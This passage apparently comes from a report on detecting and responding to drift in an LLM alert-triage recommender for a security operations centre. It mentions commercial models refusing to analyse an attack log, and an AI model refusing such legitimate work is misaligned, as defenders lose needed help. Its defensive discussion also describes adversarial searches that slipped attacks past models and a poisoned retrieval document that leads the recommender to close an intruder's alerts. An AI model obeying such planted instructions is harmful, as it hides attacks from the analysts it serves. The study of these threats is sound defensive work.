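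The method guarantees that at most 5% of harmless alerts will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. This guarantee requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks this condition, so the false-alarm rate becomes unreliable when the SOC most needs the monitor. Kisielewicz and colleagues also cite work in which attackers broke the guarantee of a conformal threshold for intrusion detection by deliberately changing their inputs.

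The monitor can also miss new attacks. ModernBERT gave many path traversal requests the same scores as normal traffic. If the strangeness score were based on ModernBERT's own output, these requests would probably get unremarkable p-values.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A model that contradicts itself on a case is more likely to be wrong about it. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, used this idea in a system that plans how to recover from an attack. At each step the model proposes N actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each one. The system then calculates the consistency

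λ = exp(−(β/N) Σᵢ (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

where Tᵢ is the predicted remaining time after action i, T̄ is the average prediction, and β controls how heavily the formula penalises disagreement. A value of 1 means full agreement.

The researchers used three actions and a β of 0.9, and measured time as the number of actions still needed. The system accepted an action only if λ was above 0.9. Predictions of 6, 6 and 6 give a λ of 1, so the system picks one of the three actions. Predictions of 6, 6 and 7 give a λ of 0.82, so the system abstains, gets feedback from an expert or a simulated copy of the network, and asks the model to try again.

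Abstaining reduced the share of hallucinated actions (those that didn't shorten the expected recovery) from 6% to 2% on 25 incidents from four public datasets. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of the requests were unnecessary.

Hammar and colleagues set the threshold using 100 past cases in which the chosen action was hallucinated, so that at most 5% of such actions should pass. This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. The study didn't follow the system over time, but a SOC could track how often its recommender disagrees with itself and treat a lasting rise as a possible sign of drift.

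Sending the same request to a model again can't expose an error that it makes every time. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran an automated search that kept editing withheld attacks until a model let them through. The search got 43% of the attacks past Jev within 300 queries. When the researchers sent those successful requests again, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers. The search got 26% past Clef within 150 queries, and these attacks still got through when repeated because Clef gave the same answer each time. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, a majority vote over several investigations was one of the five approaches that missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts.

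### A second model as judge

The SOC can also ask a language model to review a sample of the recommendations, but how separate this reviewer is from the original model matters. When Tsegai and colleagues had a model review its own decisions in the same conversation, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. When the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong.

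In a system called AIDA, one component challenges the proposed decision without seeing the original reasoning, and a separate judge weighs both sides. The judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and didn't reverse any correct ones. AIDA missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other approaches sent 8.5% to 14.0%.

The test was narrow, however. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts, slightly more than AIDA did. The results are therefore weak evidence that a judge would catch subtler attacks.

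A judge is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the recommender. Suppose the invented SOC's recommender wrongly closes four real attacks a day and a judge reviews every closure. A judge that catches 80% of attacks independently of the recommender would miss fewer than one a day on average, while one that makes the same mistakes as the recommender would miss all four.

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created each of the seven missed errors by deleting information from a paper. A SOC may face the same problem if the recommender's summary leaves out the one log entry that reveals an attack and the judge sees only the summary.

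The judge should therefore have access to the original logs and enough time to use them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for wrong figures in drafts that another AI had written. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line.

Too much explanation can also make a judge reject good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that model reviewers caught over 99% of planted errors when they were shown the contrary evidence. But they wrongly rejected up to 21 percentage points more of the correct work as the descriptions of how it was done got longer. If the SOC starts showing its judge longer explanations, disagreements may increase even though the recommender hasn't changed.

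### Why override rates mislead

The override rate is the share of recommendations that analysts reject or change. It is easy to collect, but it depends on how carefully analysts check. If analysts check every recommendation and correct every error, a 5% error rate produces a 5% override rate. If the error rate doubles to 10% but analysts check only half the recommendations, the override rate is still 5%.

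Analysts seem to check less as they get used to a tool. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulation in which analysts using an assistant called CyberAlly verified everything by hand at first and later intervened only when they thought it necessary. Overrides would probably have fallen during this period even if the assistant's accuracy had stayed the same.

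Overrides can also reflect local knowledge or caution. In the field study *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, six analysts used an AI companion on 108 tickets and removed its recommended action from 34 of them. In two cases, someone had already taken the action. The companion also labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same type of network tunnel, which students at the university often used for ordinary purposes, a fact the companion could not look up.

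In seven tickets, the companion labelled an alert malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. The researchers considered one of these to be a clear error and the other six to be judgement calls. No analyst changed a benign finding to malicious. This could mean the companion missed no malicious alerts, but the analysts had read its reasoning before deciding, so they weren't an independent check.

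People may notice an error without changing the result. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They revised their own ratings in 17% of cases where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong, so revisions were a weak sign of whether the AI was wrong. Their stated agreement was a better sign, as they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors but only 10% of the correct output. A SOC could ask analysts how far they agree with a recommendation as well as whether they followed it.

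Analysts' confidence is also a poor guide to whether recommendations have become worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed those defects.

Teams can make overrides more useful by having people record their own judgement before they see the recommendation and give reasons whether they agree or disagree, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests. It also suggests auditing some of the agreements. Overrides still can't reveal attacks among the 1,600 alerts that the invented SOC's recommender closes, because no analyst sees those alerts.

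A rise in overrides may also be a late sign of declining quality. In *Your AI Is Probably Degrading. Do You Know When?*, Clifton Thomas of the security company ReliaQuest claims that quality has usually been declining for weeks before analysts start to override recommendations. Thomas gives no data for this, and ReliaQuest sells a product that monitors AI quality.

### Blind audits of closed alerts

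In a blind audit, people review a sample of alerts without seeing the model's recommendation. The SOC should draw most of the sample from closed alerts, where missed attacks would otherwise stay hidden.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found that language models in a simulated SOC removed about 90% of the false alarms they received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale counted an attack as lost only if no alert about it remained in the analysts' queue. Auditors should also distinguish removed alerts from lost attacks, because analysts may already have found an attack through another alert.

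Audits are slow when missed attacks are rare. At 95% recall, the invented SOC's recommender closes one attack a day among 1,600 alerts. If staff audit 50 closed alerts chosen at random, they find a missed attack on average every

1,600 / (50 × 1) = 32 days

At 80% recall, four attacks a day are missed, and staff find one about every 8 days. A single find is therefore weak evidence that recall has fallen. The SOC could raise an alarm after four finds in 30 days. At 95% recall, that would happen by chance in about 1.5% of 30-day periods. But after a full month at 80% recall, the chance of an alarm would still be only about 52%.

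This calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. If auditors recognised only 80% of attacks, they would find one every 40 days before the fall and every 10 days after it. The SOC can measure the share that auditors recognise by adding a few known attacks to their sample.

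The SOC would find missed attacks sooner if it audited low-confidence alerts more heavily. Suppose half the missed attacks are among the 160 closed alerts with the lowest confidence. If staff spend 25 of their daily reviews on this group and 25 on the other 1,440 alerts, they find a missed attack about every 12 days before the fall and every 3 days after it. The SOC shouldn't spend all its reviews on the low-confidence group, because a recommender can also be confident about attacks it misses. The SOC must also correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates recall.

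### Planted tests

A planted test is a known attack that the SOC places in the alert stream to see whether the recommender escalates it. The SOC knows the right answer, so it learns the result at once. The recommender must not be able to distinguish a planted test from a real alert, so the SOC should keep its list of tests where the recommender can't read it. The SOC should also make sure a test can't lock a real account.

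Suppose the invented SOC plants 40 attacks a day and raises an alarm if the recommender misses six or more. If the recommender has recall r on these attacks and the results are independent, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − Σₘ₌₀⁵ C(40, m) · (1 − r)ᵐ · r⁴⁰⁻ᵐ

where C(40, m) is the number of ways to choose which m attacks the recommender misses. At 95% recall, the chance is about 1.4% a day, or five false alarms a year. If recall falls to 80%, the SOC has about an 84% chance of catching the fall on the first day and 97% within two days.

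Planted tests therefore detect worse recommendations much faster than random audits do, and the SOC has time for both. The recommender would normally escalate about 38 of the 40 daily tests. With the usual 400 escalated alerts and 50 audits, this makes about 488 reviews a day, just under the limit of 500.

However, planted tests cover only attacks someone thought to plant. A team that had never considered path traversal wouldn't have noticed ModernBERT's trouble with it. Random audits may find an unexpected type of attack, if the auditor recognises it.

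Planted tests can also fail to reveal a drop in recall when the mix of known attacks changes. Suppose the 40 daily tests consist of 32 password attacks and 8 token thefts, matching the original mix of live attacks. The recommender catches every password attack but misses a quarter of the token thefts, so it fails two tests a day on average. When attackers switch mainly to token theft, live recall falls to 80%, but the recommender still fails only two tests a day. The SOC should report results separately for each type of attack and update the test mix when attackers change their methods.

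### Adding up small declines with CUSUM

An alarm that considers each day separately can miss a smaller but lasting decline. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one day to the next. It starts at zero and calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + mₜ − k)

where mₜ is the number of planted tests the recommender missed on day t, and k is an allowance for normal misses. The SOC raises an alarm when C reaches a chosen limit.

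The invented SOC expects two misses a day at 95% recall and four at 90%, so it could set k to 3 and the limit to 6. On a normal day with two misses, C would fall by one unless it was already zero. If the recommender misses 4, 5, 3, 5 and 4 tests on five successive days, C rises to 1, 3, 3, 5 and 6. The SOC raises an alarm on the fifth day because C has reached the limit, even though the recommender never missed more than five tests in one day.

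If the results are independent, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 18 months and detects a fall to 90% recall after about six days on average. A daily alarm set at seven misses would give a false alarm about once every ten months and take ten days to detect the same fall. The daily alarm set at six misses detects a sudden fall to 80% slightly faster than CUSUM, so the SOC could use both.

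CUSUM can miss a problem that lasts only a day or two, because C falls again once the misses return to normal. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own monitor, which accumulates evidence of worse calibration. The paper suggests adding a faster detector for brief changes, although this weakens protection against false alarms.

A CUSUM of missed attacks responds only when the recommender makes more mistakes, whereas PSI can respond to harmless changes in the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its monitor tests for changes that make performance unacceptably worse and limits the probability of a false alarm.

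### The signals compared

The delays below are for the invented SOC, where recall falls from 95% to 80%. Even a signal with a short delay may never show this fall.

| Signal | Delay | Checked answers needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of alerts (PSI, Kolmogorov-Smirnov) | About a day | None | Too few attacks to change the mix, or familiar alerts with a new right answer |
| Closures, confidence and empty searches | About a day | None | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
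| Conformal evaluation | About a day | Past cases | New attacks that look ordinary |
| Repeated answers | Minutes to a day | Past cases, to set the threshold | Errors the model makes every time |
| Second model as judge | Minutes to a day | A sample, to test the judge | Errors both models make and evidence neither sees |
| Analyst overrides | Possibly weeks | A sample, to see who was right | Closed alerts and analysts who have stopped checking |
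| Blind audit of 50 closed alerts a day | About 8 days to the first find, longer for proof of a fall | Yes, from the auditors | Attacks the auditors don't recognise |
| 40 planted tests a day | 84% chance of an alarm on the first day | Yes, known in advance | Attacks nobody planted and changes in the attack mix |

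## Deciding when to hand work back to people

An alarm can show that the recommender has got worse, but analysts might do even worse without the recommender. Analysts at the hypothetical SOC can review only 500 of its 2,000 daily alerts, so each alert they take back from the model leaves them less time for the rest. Before it withdraws the model, the SOC has to estimate how much harm the model's mistakes now cause and how many attacks its analysts would catch on their own.

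### The cost of one more review

Take a single alert that the recommender proposes to close. A review is worthwhile if

p · L > c + d

where p is the probability that the alert is a real attack, L is the loss if nobody looks at it, c is the cost of the analyst's time, and d is the cost of the delay that the review imposes on other alerts.

Suppose a review costs $15, a missed attack costs $20,000, and no other alerts are waiting, so d is zero. The dollar figures in this example are invented. The break-even probability is 15/20,000, or 0.075%. At 95% recall, one in 1,600 closed alerts (0.0625%) is an attack, so closing an alert has an expected cost of $12.50, slightly less than a review. At 80% recall, four in 1,600 (0.25%) are attacks, and the expected cost rises to $50.

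The result depends heavily on L. If a missed attack costs more than $24,000, the closed alerts are worth reviewing even at 95% recall, and if it costs less than $6,000, they aren't worth reviewing even at 80%. L should include only the damage that a review would prevent, so if another alert would expose the same attack an hour later, L is the cost of the damage done in that hour. If analysts recognise only 80% of the attacks they review, the break-even probability rises to 0.094%.

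The rule is more useful when the SOC applies it to groups of alerts. Suppose again that half the missed attacks are among the 160 closed alerts with the lowest confidence. At 95% recall, 0.31% of this group are attacks, which is well above break-even, so the SOC should already be reviewing them. Only 0.035% of the other 1,440 are attacks. When recall falls to 80%, the shares rise to 1.25% and 0.14%, and every closed alert is worth reviewing. But the SOC has only 100 spare reviews a day, and its audits and planted tests already use most of them.

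Reviewing a closed alert delays work on other alerts, and that delay can cost more than the analyst's time. Suppose an analyst has 30 escalated alerts waiting, 5% of them are real attacks, and each hour of delay in finding an attack costs $500. If the analyst first spends ten minutes on a closed alert, an average of 1.5 attacks wait ten minutes longer, at a cost of $125. Including the analyst's time, the review costs $140 and the break-even probability is 0.70%, so the analyst should leave the closed alert alone even at 80% recall. With only three alerts waiting, the break-even probability falls to 0.14%, and the review is worthwhile again.

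### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a machine-learning method in which one model judges each case and another decides whether to accept that judgement or pass the case to a person. In the usual version, the rule for passing cases on stays fixed after training. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for alert triage, called learning to defer with human feedback (L2DHF), that keeps learning from analysts.

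In L2DHF, four conventional classifiers jointly label each alert critical, high, medium, low or normal. The system then searches for the same alert in a store of alerts that analysts have already checked, and uses the analyst's answer if it finds a match. Otherwise, a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, either accepts the classifiers' label or defers the alert to an analyst.

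When the agent defers an alert and the analyst changes the label, it earns 9 points if the alert turns out to be critical, 7 if high, 5 if medium, 3 if low and 1 if normal. It loses 5 points if the analyst confirms the label, and gets 0 if it doesn't defer. The agent therefore learns nothing from an attack it misses, because it gets 0 whether the label it accepts is right or wrong.

These rewards contain a cost rule of their own. If w is the probability that an alert is critical and the classifiers have labelled it as something milder, deferring has a positive expected reward (ignoring later rewards) when

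9w − 5(1 − w) > 0

or when w is above 36%. The invented SOC's break-even probability is 0.075%. To match it, the reward for a correction would have to be about 1,300 times the penalty for an unnecessary deferral. Jalalvand and colleagues say that users can adjust the values, and a SOC where attacks are rare would have to change them drastically.

The researchers simulated twelve weeks of work with an average of 400 alerts an hour, drawn from two public datasets of network attacks. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The simulation used the datasets' true labels as the analyst's answers, so the analyst never made a mistake. The table gives the results for critical alerts.

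| | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct labels, classifiers alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Correct labels, fixed rule (defer unless three of four classifiers agree) | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Correct labels, L2DHF, among alerts it processed | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share of critical alerts that L2DHF processed | 99.7% | 63% |

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 is probably misleading. L2DHF processes alerts in order of the severity the classifiers assigned and stops when the analyst's time runs out. A critical alert that the classifiers labelled normal is therefore among the last to be processed, if it is reached at all. L2DHF processed 348 of the 553 critical alerts, almost exactly the number the classifiers had already labelled correctly (about 345). For the other 205, the paper uses the classifiers' average accuracy, but their true accuracy on those alerts could be far lower. L2DHF may have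 corrected few of the critical alerts in this dataset.

The improvement on UNSW-NB15 is more convincing, but the classifiers never labelled an attack in that dataset as normal. L2DHF got better at ranking attacks by severity, which is easier than finding the ones a recommender has wrongly closed. It also deferred fewer alerts over time, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 an hour in the last 500. On CICIDS2017, the rate stayed at 13 an hour.

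The experiment didn't test drift, because Jalalvand and colleagues kept the classifiers unchanged for the twelve weeks and drew all the alerts from the same data. They also acknowledge that L2DHF cannot revise an analyst's mistake after storing it. Limited testing is common in alert-screening research. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey had evidence from real SOCs.

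*PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) connects human review to drift more directly. Its system leaves a trained alert screener unchanged but monitors its scores for a shift. A shift triggers requests for people to label some alerts close to the cut-off and some with high scores. A SOC could use a similar trigger to get more labels without taking any work away from the model. However, it would still need random audits, because an attack the screener scored as clearly harmless would fall in neither group.

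### A cut-off that responds to backlog and drift

Most research on deferral treats a human answer as having a fixed price, although a team of fixed size gets slower as its queue grows. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, include the queue in a mathematical model. Each task arrives with a risk score s between 0 and 1. The system either handles the task itself or escalates it to a pool of reviewers, and it should escalate when

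C(s, θ) ≥ c + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

Here C(s, θ) is the expected cost of the system's mistakes on a task with score s when its reliability is in state θ, and c is the cost of a review. V(q, θ) is the lowest achievable expected cost from now on, starting with q tasks in the queue. The difference in square brackets is how much one more queued task adds to future costs, which is d in the single-alert rule. Since C rises with s, the system needs only a cut-off score for each combination of queue length and reliability, and it escalates every task that scores at or above it.

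The risk cut-off for handing a task to a reviewer rises with the backlog because each extra task adds more delay than the one before. An extra task causes almost no delay when reviewers are idle, but holds up everything behind it when they are all busy. As the queue grows, the system therefore keeps more of the moderately risky tasks so that reviewers can get to the riskiest ones in reasonable time.

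Drift can lower or raise the cut-off for sending a task to a human reviewer. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, a review costs 2 and the system's expected error cost is 50s² when it is reliable and 100s² during drift. With no delay cost, the cut-off for s falls from 0.20 to 0.14 when drift begins. With a delay cost of 6, meaning that one more task in the queue adds 6 to future costs, it falls from 0.40 to 0.28. But drift also sends more tasks to reviewers, which makes future queues longer. If this raised the delay cost from 6 to 16, the cut-off during drift would be 0.42, above the 0.40 that applied before drift.

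Wang and Rachev's proof that the cut-off falls therefore assumes that drift raises the loss from errors by at least as much as the loss from delay, whatever the task and the queue length. Their simulation seems to break this assumption, because drift adds no error loss to a task with a risk score of zero, but the cut-off still fell. A SOC can reasonably expect to escalate more during drift, but a badly overloaded team might be right to escalate less.

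The model also gives a limit beyond which no cut-off can keep the system both safe and manageable. For each state, the organisation decides how much risk it will let the system handle alone, which fixes the minimum number of tasks that people must review. The queue stays finite in the long run if

Σ_θ π_θ · m_θ < K

where π_θ is the share of time spent in state θ, m_θ is the minimum number of reviews needed per day in that state, and K is the number that reviewers can complete per day. If the left side is larger than K, the queue grows without end or the organisation has to accept more risk than it had allowed.

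Suppose the invented SOC must review 400 alerts a day normally and 1,000 during drift. With a capacity of 500 a day, it satisfies the condition as long as drift is present less than one sixth of the time. But a ten-day episode of drift would leave 5,000 alerts unread. With 100 spare reviews a day, the team would need another 50 days to clear them, and an attacker could finish in that time. A SOC should therefore also check whether it can keep up during a single episode.

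#### The simulated savings

Wang and Rachev tested the model on a simulated content-moderation service that receives ten posts a minute. Five reviewers each check 1.2 posts a minute. The paper gives their total capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, although five times 1.2 is 6. Either rate is too low for the reviewers to check every post. Drift begins after 20 minutes on average and lasts 5 minutes.

| Policy | Average total cost | Average posts waiting or in review | Severe-error rate |
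|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed cut-off | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Cut-off adjusts to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Cut-off adjusts to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

Nearly all the saving comes from adjusting to the queue. Adjusting to drift as well cuts the total cost by only another 3.5%, but it reduces severe errors by 45%. A SOC that cares mainly about rare, serious misses might find that worthwhile.

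However, the paper's fixed cut-off is a weak benchmark. Wang and Rachev blame its poor result partly on massive queues, but its average queue was 0.22 posts, which means it sent reviewers under 3% of the posts. By the standard formula for such a queue, a fixed cut-off of about 0.31 would send them about four posts a minute. With the paper's inputs, and assuming its costs are per minute, this would cost about 24 (14 for errors, 8 for reviews and 2 for waiting), which is less than any policy in the table. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a well-chosen fixed cut-off has a high cost, and the policy that adjusts to drift may not be optimal either.

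The simulation also assumes that the current reliability state is always known and that reviewers never make mistakes or get tired. In practice, a SOC may need days to detect drift. Wang and Rachev recommend switching automatically to lower cut-offs when a PSI or Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor raises an alarm. This could flood analysts needlessly, because PSI gives false alarms on small batches. It would be safer to respond to such an alarm with extra tests and make larger changes only when the recommender has missed known attacks.

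### Comparing whole workflows

If the invented SOC switches the recommender off, its analysts can read 500 of the 2,000 alerts. If they read them in random order, they would find 5 of the 20 attacks on average. Fixed rules could help by ranking the alerts first. Suppose the 500 highest-ranked alerts contain 14 attacks. At 80% recall, the recommender still passes 16 attacks to the analysts, so switching it off would make things worse.

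The SOC also has options between these two. The table compares them on a day when attackers have switched mainly to stealing session tokens, assuming analysts recognise every attack they read.

| Workflow | Reviews | Attacks found, of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommender before the fall | 400 | 19 |
| Recommender at 80% recall | 400 | 16 |
| The same, plus 100 of the least confident closures | 500 | about 17 |
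| The same, plus 100 session-token alerts that it closed | 500 | about 18.5 |
| Human-only, ranked by fixed rules | 500 | 14 |
| Human-only, in random order | 500 | 5 |

While the recommender's performance is falling, the best option is for analysts to take back only the session-token alerts. There are 212 of these a day, and the recommender escalates about 50. The four attacks it misses are among the other 162. Analysts have time to review 100 of those, so they would find two or three of the missed attacks. To free that time, the SOC would have to suspend the blind audits and planted tests, and would then learn little about any further decline. As a compromise, it could suspend the audits for a few days and keep some of the planted tests.

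With the best human-only workflow, the SOC would miss two more attacks a day than with the drifted recommender, and those misses would cost $40,000 a day at the invented price. Withdrawing the recommender saves money only when its recall falls below 70%, the share of attacks that people find with the help of fixed rules. Without those rules, its recall would have to fall below 25%. A SOC with enough staff to read every alert would find all 20 attacks under the same assumption, so it should withdraw a failing model much sooner.

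The SOC also has to measure the 70% by running its fixed rules on the same recent attacks it uses to test the recommender. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* warns that rigid, predefined rules often fail to adapt to new attack patterns. So the change that lowered the recommender's recall could have lowered the rules' recall too. If the rules now rank only 10 of the 20 attacks among the top 500, the SOC should keep the recommender until its recall falls below 50%.

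### When measured recall is a poor guide

The comparison works only if the SOC roughly knows the recommender's current recall, which it may not after an unannounced provider change. Suppose the SOC believes that recall either is still 80% or has fallen to 40%. If the chance of the lower figure is above 25%, the expected recall is below 70%, and the human-only workflow is the better choice.

Testing can quickly reduce this uncertainty. If the recommender misses 8 of 40 planted tests on one day, its recall on such attacks is probably between 65% and 90%, so it could still be below 70%. If it misses 40 of 200 tests over five days, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%, and the SOC can be fairly confident that the recommender still does better than the fixed rules. It may therefore be sensible to withdraw the model briefly and continue the tests by shadow running it, even if the SOC expects to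 bring it back.

Suspected tampering is a stronger reason to withdraw the model, because an attacker can use it to hide without lowering its average recall. Suppose an intruder adds a document to the retrieval index with instructions to treat one server's traffic as approved. The recommender may still catch 95% of planted tests while closing every alert about the intruder. The human-only workflow misses more attacks overall, but the intruder can no longer use the model to hide. The SOC should also stop using any past verdicts or summaries that the document could have influenced.

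A model that can act without approval needs a lower threshold for intervention because the SOC may be unable to undo its actions. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) study what they call behavioural drift, in which an AI agent loses track of its task partway through. They distinguish cases by what the agent did after it went wrong. If a passing error led it only to read information, restarting it from an earlier step is enough. If a poisoned email or document misled it, it will find the same text after a restart and may go wrong again. If it changed something outside itself, such as a database record, a restart won't undo the change.

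Their system relies on a separate detector to supply a suspected point of failure. From there, it works backwards through the agent's steps, lists any changes the agent made and checks which are reversible. For now, it hands the case to a person if the agent made any change, even a reversible one, but the researchers plan to let it undo reversible changes later. They tested it on simulated tasks in everyday apps, not on security work.

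A SOC can apply the same distinction to permissions. If a recommender ends a user's session by mistake, the user can sign in again, but deleting a mailbox or wiping a server may destroy the only evidence of an attack. The SOC could leave quick, reversible actions automatic during mild drift and require approval for the rest. Approval should be fast, because the recent EvilTokens phishing activity took only 85 minutes. An attacker who can influence the model could still abuse reversible actions, for example by locking out the security team, so the SOC should stop all automatic action if it suspects tampering.

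### Modes between normal operation and human-only work

The SOC should decide in advance which tasks people will take back from the model, when, and who will make that decision. The table lists four modes for the invented SOC, the strictest being the human-only workflow. The thresholds are based on the 40 planted tests a day described earlier, and another SOC would need different numbers.

| Mode | What the model still does | Enter when | Who decides to enter | Return when |
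|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Closes and ranks alerts, takes permitted actions | The return conditions below are met | SOC manager and the tool's owner | Not applicable |
| Approval required | Closes and ranks alerts, recommends actions | It misses 6 of 40 tests in a day, takes a harmful action, or changes without explanation | Shift lead | At most 12 misses in 200 tests over five days, and an explanation for the alarm |
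| Selected alert types withdrawn | Works on the remaining types, takes no action without approval | It misses 8 of the last 40 tests of one type | Shift lead | No misses in 29 new tests of that type |
| Human-only | Nothing on live alerts, though shadow running may continue | It misses 24 of 80 tests over two days, its recall could plausibly be below 70%, or someone may have tampered with it | Shift lead | At most 12 misses in 200 shadow tests, and no remaining sign of tampering |

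The SOC doesn't have to pass through the modes in order. It should go straight to human-only work if it suspects tampering, and it may never need that mode if only one type of alert is affected. After human-only work, it should return to the approval mode first, so that the model doesn't get back its other work and its permission to act on the same day.

Analysts must approve actions such as locking an account, but not closures. They have time for 500 reviews a day, so if they had to approve 1,600 closures, they would probably accept most of them without looking. The SOC would then have records of human review without the protection that review is meant to provide.

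The threshold for restoring the model needs to be stricter than the threshold for restricting it. Suppose the SOC restricted the model after any day with five or more misses and restored it after any day with four or fewer. A model with a steady true recall of 90% would have five or more misses on about 37% of days, so the SOC would change modes on nearly half of all days. Analysts could easily lose track of whether the model was closing alerts. Under the stricter return rule of at most 12 misses in 200 tests, a model with 90% recall has only a 3% chance of passing in a given five-day period, while one with 95% recall has an 80% chance.

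Test results for a single alert type are less certain because the SOC runs fewer tests. At eight token-theft tests a day, it needs five days to collect 40. The model would miss eight or more of the 40 about 4% of the time if its recall for token theft were at the 90% minimum, and about 82% of the time if recall were 75%. If analysts find several real token thefts among closed alerts sooner, the SOC shouldn't wait for a statistical threshold, because it already has good evidence that the model is missing a current attack.

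The shift lead can tighten restrictions alone because a delay could let more attacks through, and an unnecessary restriction can be lifted later. Restoring the model needs a second person, ideally one who isn't under pressure from the day's backlog. For hospitals, *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* recommends continued monitoring and a governance committee whose members understand both the AI system and its clinical use. A SOC could have a similar group set the thresholds and review each withdrawal, but a committee is too slow to make the first decision during an attack.

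### The University of Michigan's sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital withdrew a model after conditions changed. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within the next six hours. It scores patients from 0 to 100, and Michigan sent an alert when the score reached 6. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many of them.

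*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later examined whether the data supported the nurses. Across 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 1,363 three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

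Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the increase doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses found the number of alerts untenable. In the single-alert rule, d had risen sharply, which could justify a pause even if p hadn't changed.

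The pause may also have done little harm. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent validation of the model found a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 33%, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Nurses and doctors were still watching the patients, so they could notice sepsis without an alert. The invented SOC has no such backup for the alerts its recommender closes.

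Michigan's nurses could notice the problem because it added to their workload, but a fall in the hypothetical SOC's recall doesn't lengthen its queue. A SOC that waited for complaints, as Michigan in effect did, could leave a failing recommender in place for months.

Security teams may also switch to another model instead of returning to human-only work, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse its attack log. A spare model is useful when the first one refuses requests or goes offline. When the problem is drift, the SOC would have to test the spare on the same recent attacks before relying on it, because the spare can struggle with the same new attacks even if it hasn't changed.

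## Running security response without the model

Once the shift lead withdraws the recommender, the invented SOC has to stop it from acting, which a prepared team can do within an hour. The SOC's staff can read only 500 of its 2,000 daily alerts, so they have to choose which ones to leave unread.

### The first hour

The steps that limit damage come first.

1. Revoke the model's permissions. Disable the accounts and keys it uses to close alerts and change systems, then check that a test alert stays open. The recommender should have its own accounts, because disabling shared ones would also stop ordinary response software.
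2. Pause its queued actions. The response software may still hold steps that the model ordered earlier, such as isolating a group of machines at midnight. A person can then release the sensible ones. Leave any accounts that the model has already locked until somebody checks them, because an attacker may control some of them.
3. Preserve the logs. Copy the model's inputs, outputs, prompts and retrieval index before anyone changes them, and switch off automatic deletion.
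4. Announce the mode. Tell every shift, the helpdesk and any customers when the model stopped, which jobs it no longer does and who can bring it back.
5. Rank new alerts by fixed rules and asset value.
6. Reopen recent closures that carry a high risk, without showing reviewers the model's verdict.
7. Call in reserves.

A simple way to rank alerts is to multiply the chance that each one is a real attack by the loss if the attack succeeds. For example, if a detection rule is right 0.5% of the time, its alert on a server whose loss would cost $200,000 scores $1,000. An alert from a rule that is right 5% of the time, on a laptop whose loss would cost $5,000, scores $250, so analysts check it later even though it is ten times as likely to be real. The SOC should estimate these chances from alerts that people have checked, not from the model's decisions to close alerts.

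### Which closed alerts to reopen on the first day

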